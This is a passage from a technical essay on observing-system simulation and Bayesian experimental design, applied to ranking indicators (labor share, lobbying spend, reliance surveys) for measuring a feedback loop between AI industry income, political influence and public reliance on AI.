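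Detecting small differences between candidates takes many rounds. If errors are normally distributed, a typical error calculated from 200 rounds is uncertain by about 5%, and one from 2,000 rounds by about 1.6%. The office can reduce the number of rounds needed by using the same truth runs for every candidate, so that an unusually easy or difficult history affects them all.

### A formula for nearly linear models

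Researchers have used a shortcut called quantitative network design to plan measurements of carbon dioxide and sea ice. It needs only the size of each observation's error and the observation's sensitivity, which is how much the observed quantity changes when a coupling strength changes by one unit. Kaminski and Rayner (2017), in *Guiding the evolution of the observing system for the carbon cycle*, explain that the method doesn't require synthetic observations.

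To find the sensitivities, the office runs the model once with its best guesses, then changes one coupling slightly and runs it again. Three couplings require four runs. It then calculates:

posterior covariance = (prior precision + Σ *s* *s*ᵀ / *σ*²)⁻¹

A covariance matrix is a table with the variance of each coupling on its diagonal. The other entries show whether errors in two couplings tend to occur together. The prior precision is the inverse of the prior covariance. For each observation, *s* is the column of sensitivities, *s* *s*ᵀ is the table of their products, and *σ*² is the error variance. The symbol Σ means the office adds these tables for all the observations. The result is an information matrix of the kind Iskrev and Ritto used to rank economic series.

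With one coupling and a sensitivity of 1, the formula reduces to the update from the first section, where the inverse variances 1/4 and 1/1 added up to 1.25.

*Exploring the utility of quantitative network design* (Kaminski, Kauker and colleagues, 2015) uses the method to compare flight paths for measuring Arctic sea ice. It distinguishes an observation's relevance, which depends on its sensitivity, from its quality, which depends on its error. The formula divides the square of the sensitivity by the square of the error, so doubling the sensitivity helps as much as halving the error. An office can therefore improve its data by finding an indicator that responds more strongly or by measuring the current one more accurately.

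Kaminski and Rayner point out that if a problem is linear and its errors follow a bell curve, the error in a single full OSSE is a random draw from the distribution that the shortcut formula describes. Averaging many OSSEs would therefore give the same answer as the formula, if the estimating model is right.

A model can also be wrong about the level of an indicator and still rank it correctly. Kaminski and Rayner require realistic sensitivities, but they allow for errors in the level by increasing the assumed data error. A model of society might predict twice the actual lobbying total but correctly predict how much the total rises when AI companies earn more. If the model is wrong about that increase, the ranking will be wrong too.

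*Posterior Uncertainty Estimation via a Monte Carlo Procedure Specialized for Data Assimilation* (2023) notes that researchers can calculate the full covariance matrix when a model has few parameters and takes little compute to run. Larger models need approximations based on random samples. A model of society with a dozen links would be small enough for the exact calculation.

### Two ways to score the result

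The office can score a set of indicators by how uncertain it leaves one quantity, but the score depends heavily on which quantity the office picks. Kaminski and Rayner describe a 1996 study, led by Rayner, of where to add a carbon dioxide station to best estimate how much carbon the world's oceans absorb. The best place was the Amazon rainforest, because the land there was the largest source of uncertainty in the global carbon budget and measuring it also narrowed the estimate for the oceans. This no longer worked when the researchers wanted separate figures for each ocean region.

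The other common score is the expected information gain, which covers all the couplings at once:

information gain = ½ ln(determinant of prior covariance / determinant of posterior covariance)

The determinant is a single number that shrinks as the range of plausible combinations narrows. Halving the standard deviation of one coupling, with the others unchanged, gives an information gain of 0.69. The gain is "expected" because it is an average over the data the office might receive.

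Information gain is convenient when an office has no single question in mind. But it gives the same score for halving the uncertainty of any coupling, even one that hardly affects what the office wants to know.

### A loop with three links

The example has three variables. *W* is income shifted from labor to AI, *P* is the AI industry's political influence, and *R* is people's reliance on AI for information. Each year they change as follows:

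next year's *W* = *W* + *cR*

next year's *P* = *P* + *aW*

next year's *R* = *R* + *bP*

AI income buys political influence with strength *a*. Influence increases reliance on AI with strength *b*, perhaps because governments adopt the industry's products. Reliance shifts more income to AI with strength *c*. These are three of the six links that Kulveit and colleagues describe. Unlike the toy model in the first section, this model has no healing.

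All three variables start at a known value of 10, in arbitrary units, and the best guess for each link is 0.1. At these values, all three grow by 10% a year. If they all grow at the same yearly rate *g*, then *gW* = *cR*, *gP* = *aW* and *gR* = *bP*. Multiplying the three equations gives *g*³ = *abc*, so near the best guess, a change of 0.03 in any one link changes the growth rate by about 0.01.

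The prior standard deviation of each link is 0.05. If their errors are independent, the standard deviation of the growth rate is:

√(3 × 0.05²) / 3 = 0.0289

The office observes each indicator once a year for five years. Labor share measures *W*, lobbying spend measures *P*, and a survey of reliance on AI measures *R*. (Labor share falls when *W* rises, but the sign doesn't matter here.) Society has no random shocks, and the estimating model has the right equations.

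The sensitivities follow from the yearly steps. After one year, *W* is 10 + 10*c*, so its sensitivity to *c* is 10. In the second year, *R* has grown to 11 and the sensitivity rises to 21. A change in *c* reaches *P* a year after it reaches *W*, and *R* a year after that. Because the loop is symmetrical, one table covers all three links:

| Year | Level of each variable | Sensitivity to the link pointing into the variable | Sensitivity to the link before that | Sensitivity to the remaining link |
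|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.00 | 10.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 12.10 | 21.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 3 | 13.31 | 33.10 | 3.10 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 14.64 | 46.42 | 6.41 | 0.41 |
| 5 | 16.11 | 61.10 | 11.05 | 1.05 |

For *P*, the three columns refer to *a*, *c* and *b*.

The last assumption is that the errors are independent from year to year, with standard deviations of 10 for labor share, 2.5 for lobbying and 5 for reliance, in the model's units. Labor share has the largest error because inflation and many other things affect it. These standard deviations are not estimated from the real series in the previous section.

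### What each indicator reveals

For lobbying data, the squares of the direct sensitivities, from 10² to 61.10², add up to about 7,525. Dividing by the error variance, 2.5² = 6.25, gives 1,204. Adding the prior precision of *a*, 1 / 0.05² = 400, gives a total precision of 1,604, so the standard deviation of *a* falls to about 1 / √1,604 = 0.025. Uncertainty about the other links raises it to 0.0256.

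The same lobbying data add only 28 to the precision of *c* and 0.2 to that of *b*. The full matrix calculation gives these standard deviations:

| Data | *a*: AI income to political influence | *b*: political influence to reliance | *c*: reliance to AI income | Growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0500 | 0.0500 | 0.0500 | 0.0289 |
| Labor share | 0.0500 | 0.0499 | 0.0459 | 0.0278 |
| Reliance | 0.0497 | 0.0379 | 0.0500 | 0.0260 |
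| Lobbying | 0.0256 | 0.0500 | 0.0495 | 0.0236 |

As in the flood experiments, each indicator mainly provides information about the link pointing into the variable it measures, because that link changes the variable directly. The other links act through one or two intermediate steps, each of which takes a year and passes on only about a tenth of the change. In this model, labor share provides almost no information about *a*, so an office would learn little from it about how AI income affects politics.

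This result depends partly on the office knowing *W* fairly well at the start, because it needs *W* to estimate *a* from changes in *P*. If *W* were very uncertain, labor share would help more with *a*.

The lobbying data improve the estimate of the growth rate more than the estimates of the individual links. The standard deviation of the growth rate is 0.0236. It would be 0.0249 if the remaining errors in the links were unrelated, but the errors in *a* and *c* partly cancel. Rapid growth in *P* could mean that AI income buys a lot of influence or that AI income is growing quickly. An estimate that puts *a* too high therefore tends to put *c* too low, which leaves their average closer to the truth.

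Lobbying comes first only because it has the smallest assumed error. The three variables have identical positions in the loop, so the indicators would tie if their errors were equal. An office that cut the error of its labor-share data from 10 to 5 would get a standard deviation of 0.0260, the same as it would get from reliance data.

### Time and movement

Later observations are far more informative than early ones. The fifth year contributes half of the 7,525 in the calculation above, and the first year contributes about 1%. After two years of lobbying data, the standard deviation of *a* would still be about 0.045.

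Two years of lobbying data would also contain no information about *b*, however accurate they were, because a change in *b* doesn't reach *P* until the third year. In other cases, the missing information never becomes available. *Estimation of CO2 flux from targeted satellite observations* (Cox, 2014) studied satellites that estimate the exchange of carbon dioxide between ocean and air. It tested whether giving more weight to certain heights in the atmosphere could reveal any chosen pattern of exchange. For some patterns, no choice of weights provided any information.

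As in the rainforest model, we can learn little from data if the system barely changes. If all three variables started at 1 instead of 10, every sensitivity in the table would be a tenth as large, and the same measurement errors would hide nearly everything. Engineers can sometimes disturb the system on purpose to get more informative data. *Reinforcement Twinning via Twin-Calibrated Bayesian Policy Search and Replay-Driven Identification* (Mendez, Schena and colleagues, 2026) reserves some test runs for control actions that make a model's parameters easier to estimate. A government can't experiment so freely, but if it introduces an AI program in some regions before others, the differences between regions could also make the parameters easier to estimate.

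### When one link is less certain

Suppose the office knows less about how reliance on AI shifts income, and the prior standard deviation of *c* is 0.10 instead of 0.05. The growth rate then starts with a standard deviation of 0.0408. Measuring either lobbying or labor share reduces it to 0.0339, while measuring reliance reduces it only to 0.0387. Labor share has moved from last place to a tie for first, although its measurement error has not changed.

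Data are more useful when they measure something the office knows less about. Labor share reduces the standard deviation of *c* from 0.10 to 0.076, which helps a lot now that *c* is the main source of uncertainty. Lobbying data reduce it only to 0.096, but they are still about as useful as labor share because they also provide a good estimate of *a* and because the errors in *a* and *c* still partly cancel.

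Information gain gives a different ranking. With the wider prior, lobbying scores 0.74, reliance 0.29 and labor share 0.28. Lobbying stays far ahead because it roughly halves the uncertainty about one link, and the score doesn't account for the fact that *c* now contributes most to uncertainty about the growth rate. An office that wants to know how fast the loop grows should rank indicators by how much they reduce uncertainty about the growth rate, and use information gain only as a secondary check.

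### How good the linear formula is here

The linear approximation is close for the indicators. If all three links were 0.15, *P* would reach 20.1 after five years, and the sensitivities give 19.8. The difference of 0.3 is small compared with the lobbying error of 2.5.

The formula is less accurate for the growth rate, which it treats as the average of the three links. The growth rate is actually the cube root of their product. With links of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.15, the average is 0.10 and the true growth rate is 0.091. If one link is zero and the others are 0.1, the loop is broken and the growth rate is zero, but the formula gives 0.067. An office that mainly wants to know whether the loop exists should use the full procedure.

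An intermediate option is to replace a nonlinear model with a linear one whose sensitivities are averages over the whole prior range, as Maio, Alexanderian and colleagues (2026) do in *Multi-type Sensor Placement for PDE-based Bayesian Inverse Problems*. They count the remaining difference between the two models as additional measurement error. They prove that, for bell-shaped priors, this method never overestimates the true information gain. An office could therefore use it without exaggerating what an indicator would contribute, as long as the original model was right.

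### Choosing a set of indicators

An office that can afford more than one indicator should compare whole sets. For every possible set, this table gives the standard deviation of the growth rate under both priors and the information gain under the original prior.

| Indicators | Growth rate, equal priors | Growth rate, *c* less certain | Information gain, equal priors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0289 | 0.0408 | 0 |
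| Labor share | 0.0278 | 0.0339 | 0.09 |
| Reliance | 0.0260 | 0.0387 | 0.29 |
| Lobbying | 0.0236 | 0.0339 | 0.71 |
| Labor share and reliance | 0.0250 | 0.0317 | 0.37 |
| Labor share and lobbying | 0.0226 | 0.0281 | 0.79 |
| Lobbying and reliance | 0.0208 | 0.0321 | 0.99 |
| All three | 0.0198 | 0.0261 | 1.07 |

Collecting all three indicators still leaves a lot of uncertainty. With equal priors, the range within two standard deviations of the best guess shrinks from about 4–16% growth a year before the data arrive to 6–14% afterwards. At those rates, the variables would take 5–17 years to double under the first range and 5–12 years under the second.

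Statistical agencies and lobbying registers already publish data on labor share and lobbying, so a real office might start with those two indicators and ask how much a survey of reliance would add. With equal priors, the survey reduces the standard deviation from 0.0226 to 0.0198, or by about 12%.

The table also shows what the office would lose by dropping an indicator from the full set. With equal priors, it loses the most by dropping lobbying. When *c* is less certain, it loses the most by dropping labor share, which raises the standard deviation from 0.0261 to 0.0321. Lobbying and labor share were tied when the office tested each indicator alone.

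#### Why separate tests don't add up

Testing each indicator in its own small model and combining the results afterwards can understate how much the indicators reduce uncertainty together. Kaminski and Rayner compared the two approaches using two sets of carbon measurements for Europe, one from a site that measures the exchange between land and air and one from distant stations that sample the atmosphere. Separately, these left uncertainties of 0.29 and 0.21 billion tons of carbon a year, and averaging the two estimates would give 0.18. Putting both sets into one model reduced the uncertainty to 0.06, because each set filled gaps in the other.

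In the three-link example, the same shortcut errs in the opposite direction. Averaging the separate estimates from lobbying and reliance appears to give a standard deviation of 0.0175, but the joint calculation gives 0.0208. The shortcut's figure is too low because both estimates rely on the same prior, which it counts twice. Separate tests can therefore make a combination look either worse or better than it is. *Arctic Mission Benefit Analysis*, which concerns satellite data for sea-ice forecasts, evaluates measurements jointly to answer questions such as how much more useful ice-thickness data become when snow-depth data are added.

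Kaminski and Rayner report that in one model, a single measuring site for each type of vegetation in Europe was enough to estimate the continent's carbon budget, but leaving out one type greatly increased the uncertainty. Lobbying and reliance leave a similar gap in the three-link example, since together they reduce the standard deviation of *c* only from 0.0500 to 0.0495. In the carbon model, atmospheric samples gave some protection against such gaps because they mix the effects of many types of vegetation. An office might similarly want one broad indicator that responds to every link, in case its specialized indicators miss one.

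#### The greedy rule

Three indicators give only eight sets to compare. If there were 30 candidates and enough money to collect five, there would be 142,506. A computer can check all of those with the formula, but running a full OSSE for each would be impractical. *Submodularity of the expected information gain in infinite-dimensional linear inverse problems* (Alexanderian and Maio, 2026) gives the example of choosing 20 sensors from 100, which has more than 10²⁰ possible sets.

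The greedy rule avoids this. The office picks the best single indicator, then the one that adds most to those already chosen, and continues until it reaches its limit. Choosing five from 30 this way takes only 140 tests. In the three-link example, the office would pick lobbying and then reliance. When *c* is less certain and the office ranks by the growth rate, it would pick lobbying and then labor share. In both cases, this is the best possible pair.

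The rule can miss the best set, but under certain conditions it can't miss by much. If all the indicators cost the same, the greedy set always achieves at least 1 − 1/*e*, or about 63%, of the information gain of the best set of that size. Crowley and Esnaola (2024), in *Submodularity of Mutual Information for Multivariate Gaussian Sources with Additive Noise*, give a more exact bound for *k* measurements:

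1 − ((*k* − 1) / *k*)^*k*

This is 75% for two measurements and 70% for three. These are worst cases, and the rule often does much better.

The guarantee depends on diminishing returns, meaning that an indicator never adds more to a large set than it would to a smaller set within it. Alexanderian and Maio prove this for linear models with bell-shaped priors and independent, bell-shaped measurement errors. In the table, reliance has an information gain of 0.29 alone and 0.28 when added to lobbying. The drop is small because the two indicators measure different links and overlap very little.

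The 63% guarantee also applies only to information gain. An office that wants the smallest error in one quantity, such as the growth rate, can still use the greedy rule, but without that guarantee. *Sensor placement minimizing the state estimation mean square error* (2020) derives a separate guarantee for greedy choices that aim for a low average squared error.

#### When indicators have different costs

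The simple rule can fail badly when indicators differ in cost. Suppose the office has $100,000. A large survey costs all of it and has an information gain of 0.30, while five other series cost $20,000 each and would add 0.29 each. Following the rule, the office buys the survey and can't afford the five series, which together would have provided almost five times as much information.

Ranking the indicators by gain per dollar can also fail. Suppose lobbying data cost $100,000, reliance data $30,000 and labor-share data $20,000. Reliance data have the highest gain per dollar, so the office buys them first. It can then no longer afford lobbying data, so it buys labor-share data. Together, the two have a gain of 0.37, compared with 0.71 for lobbying data alone.

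The simple remedy Maio and colleagues describe is to run both versions of the rule and keep the better set. This guarantees at least (1 − 1/*e*) / 2, or about 32%, of the best possible information gain for the budget, under the same conditions as before. The guarantee is weak, so an office with a short list of indicators should instead calculate the information gain of every affordable set.

#### Indicators that are useful only together

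If the guarantee fails with social data, correlated errors are the most likely reason. Alexanderian and Maio show that when errors are correlated, the information from a set of measurements is no longer the sum of each measurement's separate contribution. For an office that buys whole series, the problem arises when errors in different series are related. Errors that persist from year to year within one series needn't break the guarantee, provided that the calculation includes them.

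Inflation data on their own contain no information about any of the three links, so they would score zero under the greedy rule. But if inflation causes three-quarters of the error variance in labor share, accurate inflation data would let the office remove that part. The standard deviation of the labor-share error would fall from 10 to 5, and that of the growth rate from 0.0278 to 0.0260. Inflation data therefore become useful only once the office has labor share, which is the opposite of diminishing returns.

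A greedy search that starts with an empty set could miss such a pair, because labor share alone also looks weak. To avoid this, the office can treat labor share and inflation as a single candidate. It could do the same with lobbying totals and a count of AI bills in Congress.

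## How the ranking can change or mislead

The worked example ranked the indicators for a single purpose. Its estimating model had all the right links, and its indicators meant the same thing every year. It also counted data as useful only if they narrowed uncertainty about links already in the model. A real office couldn't rely on any of these assumptions. It could guard against each one failing, but the safeguards cost money or reduce precision.

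### The best indicator depends on the question

*The DIOS framework for optimizing infectious disease surveillance* (Cheng, Collender and colleagues, 2020) uses simulations to decide where to monitor infections. It demonstrates the method on an imaginary region with 100 possible monitoring sites, 30 of them already in use. The disease was more common near two sources of a risk factor, such as places where crowds gather. Prevalence could change sharply over a short distance in one version of the simulation and varied smoothly in the other.

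They fitted a model to the 30 existing sites, used it to generate 1,000 possible disease maps, and tried adding each of the other 70 sites. The best addition depended on both the purpose and the disease:

| Purpose | Patchy disease | Smooth disease |
|---|---|---|
| Predict prevalence at unmonitored sites | Middle of a tight cluster of unmonitored sites | Middle of a loose cluster far from the existing sites |
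| Estimate the effect of the risk factor | Site with the highest exposure | Site with lower exposure, less correlated with the existing sites |

When both purposes matter, Cheng and colleagues keep a site unless another site does better for one purpose without doing worse for the other. The sites they keep, called the Pareto set, numbered six for the smooth disease and three for the patchy one. In the three-link example, the Pareto set would include all three indicators, because each is best for a different link.

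For a short study, an office can reasonably rank indicators for a single question, the growth rate of the loop. But a survey can run for decades, and a government may later need to know the strength of a single link. The office should therefore rank the indicators separately for each likely use. Someone then has to decide which uses matter most, because a simulation can't determine that.

The purpose can also determine whether extra data help or do harm. *Some Challenges in Monitoring Epidemics* (Vasiliauskaite, Antulov-Fantulin and Helbing, 2021) took virtual measurements from a simulated epidemic. In one setup, health authorities test 80% of infected people and 6% of everyone else. The test misses 15% of infections and gives a false positive for 5% of healthy people.

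If the authorities tested only people with symptoms, the number of positive tests would rise and fall with the number of infections, which is useful for hospitals. But 85% of tests would be positive however common the disease was, so the percentage couldn't be used to estimate prevalence. Testing people without symptoms makes it possible to estimate prevalence, but it distorts the count. If 1% of 100,000 people are infected, the authorities get 977 positive results, 297 of them false. If they double the testing of people without symptoms, positive results rise by 30% even with no new infections.

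A formula can correct for this if the authorities know the testing and error rates. In the example, 14.5% of tests are positive, and the formula recovers the true prevalence of 1%. If the authorities wrongly believe that they test 75% of infected people and 10% of uninfected people, the formula gives 1.8%.

### A link the model lacks

Suppose AI companies can also increase reliance directly, for example by paying phone makers to build in their assistants. In the true society, this adds a link of strength 0.05 from AI income (*W*) to reliance (*R*). The estimating model doesn't have this link. The office collects only reliance data, and all three original links have a true strength of 0.1.

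The table shows how the estimate of *b*, the link from political influence to reliance, changes as the survey improves. The last column gives the typical actual error over many truth runs, each with new values of the original links.

| Survey error | Average estimate of *b* (true value 0.1) | Reported standard deviation | Typical actual error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.121 | 0.038 | 0.044 |
| 2.5 | 0.137 | 0.026 | 0.045 |
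| 1.25 | 0.146 | 0.015 | 0.048 |

As the data improve, the estimate gets worse and the office becomes more confident in it. With the best survey, the average estimate is three reported standard deviations from the true value.

The missing link is almost impossible to distinguish from a stronger *b* in the data. After five years, reliance reaches 19.19 in the true society, and it would reach 19.16 in a society without the extra link but with *b* at 0.15. No realistic survey could detect that difference. Collecting more data only moves the estimate closer to 0.15, whereas it would eventually help with weak identification. This problem also happens in other fields. *Bayesian Calibration of Imperfect Computer Models using Physics-Informed Priors* (2022) generates data from a detailed model of blood flow and fits them with a simpler one. The larger the omitted part, the more biased the estimate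 of one of the parameters.

An incomplete model can still answer some questions. As the survey improves, the estimated growth rate of the loop gets closer to the true rate of 11.7%, rising from 10.8% to 11.3% and then 11.6%. An office that wanted only a forecast might not mind that *b* was wrong. But a government that relied on the model would expect growth to stop if it completely blocked the link from political influence to reliance. In the true society, income and reliance would continue to increase each other, and the loop would still grow by about 7% a year.

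A fraternal twin experiment can reveal this problem before the office spends any money. If the truth run includes the direct link and the estimating model doesn't, the OSSE shows that the more expensive survey doesn't reduce the actual error in *b*, whereas an identical twin experiment would show a large improvement. Fraternal twin experiments take more modeling and computing, since four model structures give 12 pairings of a truth model with a different estimating model. They also can't reveal a link that is missing from all four models.

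Researchers can add a discrepancy term, an extra unknown that stands for whatever the model gets wrong. *Learning about physical parameters* (Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan, 2014) shows that leaving this term out can produce biased and overconfident estimates. To recover the true parameters, researchers also need realistic prior beliefs about the discrepancy, because a change in the discrepancy may fit the data just as well as a change in a parameter.

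In the three-link example, the office could add a direct link with a best guess of zero and a standard deviation of 0.05. A survey with an error of 2.5 would then give an estimate for *b* of 0.121, with a standard deviation of 0.038. This result reflects the office's uncertainty better, but the office learns much less from the survey. Even a perfect survey would only reduce the standard deviation to 0.035.

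*Learning Physics between Digital Twins with Low-Fidelity Models and Physics-Informed Gaussian Processes* (2022) finds the same trade-off. With a discrepancy term, the estimates covered the true values but were too uncertain when researchers analyzed each individual separately. Sharing information between individuals reduced the uncertainty. An office could try this with data from several countries, if the same links are missing in all of them.

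### When people react to the measurement

In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart argued that a statistical relationship tends to break down once a government uses it to control something. Suppose Congress tightened the rules on AI companies whenever their reported lobbying spending passed a certain total. The companies would have a reason to keep the reported amount below that total, however much they actually spent on influence.

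Robert Lucas, an American economist, argued in 1976 that people change their behavior when they expect policy to change, so parameters estimated under one policy may not hold under another. By this reasoning, *a*, the link from AI income to political influence, isn't constant. A company that expected stricter disclosure rules might hire fewer lobbyists and buy a newspaper instead.

US law leaves plenty of room for such shifts. Someone who spends less than 20% of their time lobbying for a client doesn't have to register as a lobbyist for that client, and the filings already miss election spending. Suppose companies move 5% of their remaining disclosed effort into other channels each year. In the three-link example, the average estimate of *a* from lobbying data would then be 0.057 instead of 0.1, with a reported standard deviation of 0.026. The office would wrongly conclude that money buys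 little influence, because companies had hidden more of their effort.

This matters less for an indicator that nobody can easily manipulate. For example, no company sets wages to change the national labor share. The information formula doesn't count this advantage of labor share. Lobbying is different because companies may want to hide their influence from voters and rivals even if no research office is tracking it.

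The people doing the measuring react too. Vasiliauskaite and colleagues warn of a "lock-in effect" in which health authorities expect more cases, test more people, find more positives and so expect even more cases. An office could fall into a similar cycle if it surveyed AI use more intensively whenever the public became worried about AI. A fixed survey schedule would prevent this but make it harder to respond to a real change.

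Researchers can test for evasion by adding truth runs in which companies respond to disclosure by moving money out of the lobbying filings. They have to guess how strong this response would be, because money that leaves the filings is hard to observe. The office can also collect data on the most likely alternatives, such as election spending and donations to think tanks. This makes evasion easier to notice but adds to the cost of tracking lobbying.

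### Ranking for the worst case

The next table puts these problems together, giving the typical actual error in the growth rate for four kinds of truth run with the linear formula and the original priors. In the last kind, the survey misses more reliance each year, as it might if people stopped noticing the AI built into their phones.

| Truth run | No new data | Labor share | Reliance | Lobbying |
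|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model and indicators are right | 0.0289 | 0.0278 | 0.0260 | 0.0236 |
| Direct link from income to reliance is missing | 0.0333 | 0.0321 | 0.0273 | 0.0287 |
| Filings capture 5% less each year | 0.0289 | 0.0278 | 0.0260 | 0.0290 |
| Survey captures 5% less each year | 0.0289 | 0.0278 | 0.0277 | 0.0236 |
| Worst case | 0.0333 | 0.0321 | 0.0277 | 0.0290 |

Lobbying data rank first if everything goes as planned and have a slightly lower average error across the four runs, but the reliance survey ranks first in the worst case. When companies evade disclosure, lobbying data are no better than no new data. A similar fault in the reliance survey does less harm because the estimating model already treats the survey as less accurate and gives it less weight.

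An office that picks reliance as the safer choice accepts a 10% larger error if the model and indicators turn out to be right. A worst-case ranking also depends on which truth runs are included. One far-fetched run can decide it, so researchers need to limit how wrong they allow the model to be.

Abdulsamad, Iqbal and colleagues (2026), in *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design*, set such a limit mathematically. They imagine an opponent who can change the process that generates the data, but only by a certain amount, and then choose the experiment that yields the most information against that opponent. It is also best to trust the data less. If the errors follow a bell curve, this means dividing their assumed variance by a number α between 0 and 1. With α at 0.25, a survey's standard error of 2.5 is treated as 5. As α approaches zero, the opponent becomes so powerful that no experiment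 is guaranteed to yield any information.

Abdulsamad and colleagues tried the method on a simulated test of two product versions with 100 people, in which results varied more than the model assumed. The standard approach assigned 41 people to the first version and 59 to the second, and its estimates had a typical error of 0.106. With α at about 0.15, the method reduced the error to 0.071, but it assigned everyone to the second version, so an experimenter who wanted to compare the two would have learned nothing new about the first. In a second simulated problem, the gain was only about 4%. Abdulsamad and colleagues acknowledge that worst-case designs can be too conservative.

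*Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference* (Barlas, Sloman and Kaski, 2025) describes a method that gives less weight to readings that look corrupted. In one simulation, an experimenter had to find two hidden objects by measuring signal strength at different points. When some readings were corrupted, an experimenter using the standard approach kept measuring in poor places and found neither object, while one using the new method found both. The method deals with outliers and wrong assumptions about noise, so it wouldn't necessarily help with a missing link.

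Tang, Sloman and Kaski (2025), in *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying*, name omitted variables as a common cause of wrong models. They point out that a wrong model does harm both when researchers use it to choose data and when they use it to interpret the data. Data that look most informative under the model may also be unrepresentative of the cases researchers care about, which can make the errors larger. They therefore give some weight to representativeness when choosing data. An office might follow this by surveying ordinary workers as well as the heavy AI users who are most informative under its model, although some of the money spent on the broader survey would be wasted if the model is right.

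### Leaving room for surprises

An indicator with no connection to any link in the models scores zero in all of these rankings, even though it could reveal a missing link. In the three-link example, the office could ask people why they started using AI, a question that would score zero under the original model. If many answered that it came with their phone, researchers would have a reason to add a direct link from company income to reliance.

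Ecologists have argued for years about whether monitoring should be targeted or broad. Researchers design targeted monitoring to decide between particular hypotheses. Broader programs, such as national bird counts, record many things in case something important turns up. *Allocating monitoring effort in the face of unknown unknowns* (Wintle, Runge and Bekessy, 2010) calls this surveillance monitoring and gives several examples of its value.

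Tasmania has surveyed its mammals by spotlight since 1975, mainly to monitor threatened species and help regulate hunting. When a contagious facial cancer began to spread among Tasmanian devils, researchers used the old surveys to link it to the fall in the devil population. They could act without waiting for a new study, for which they would have had difficulty finding uninfected populations for comparison. In the eastern United States, property owners were the first to notice a new disease in bats, and existing counts showed how fast bat numbers were falling.

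In the bat case, the data confirmed a suspicion someone already had. This suggests that an office should value long, consistent series that can serve as a baseline, even if it doesn't yet know what question it will use them to answer. Researchers can't go back and measure how well people worked before they had AI.

The ecologists Nichols and Williams object that no monitoring program is certain to catch unexpected events, and that money is too scarce to spend on the chance. Targeted studies sometimes lead to surprising discoveries too. Researchers studying the effects of cutting trees and spraying herbicide at Hubbard Brook, a forest in New Hampshire, later used the site to link air pollution to sulfate in the rain. Wintle and colleagues reply that surveillance monitoring can be justified without certainty if it is more likely than a targeted study to discover or confirm something unforeseen,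 and if the benefits of doing so are much larger than those of the targeted study.

Suppose the office could spend $1 million on targeted data that would bring benefits of $3 million. Spending it on exploratory data instead might raise the chance of catching an important surprise from 1% to 5%. The exploratory data would then be the better choice only if catching the surprise were worth more than $3 million / 0.04 = $75 million. That is a small amount compared with the value of discovering a way that people could lose control of their governments. But nobody can estimate the two probabilities with any confidence, and the same argument could justify collecting almost anything.

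With a fixed reserve, the office does not have to justify each exploratory series separately. It might set aside a tenth of its budget for open-ended questions, random samples and old series it would otherwise cancel. It can at least calculate what it gives up by comparing indicator sets with and without the indicators it would drop to pay for the reserve.
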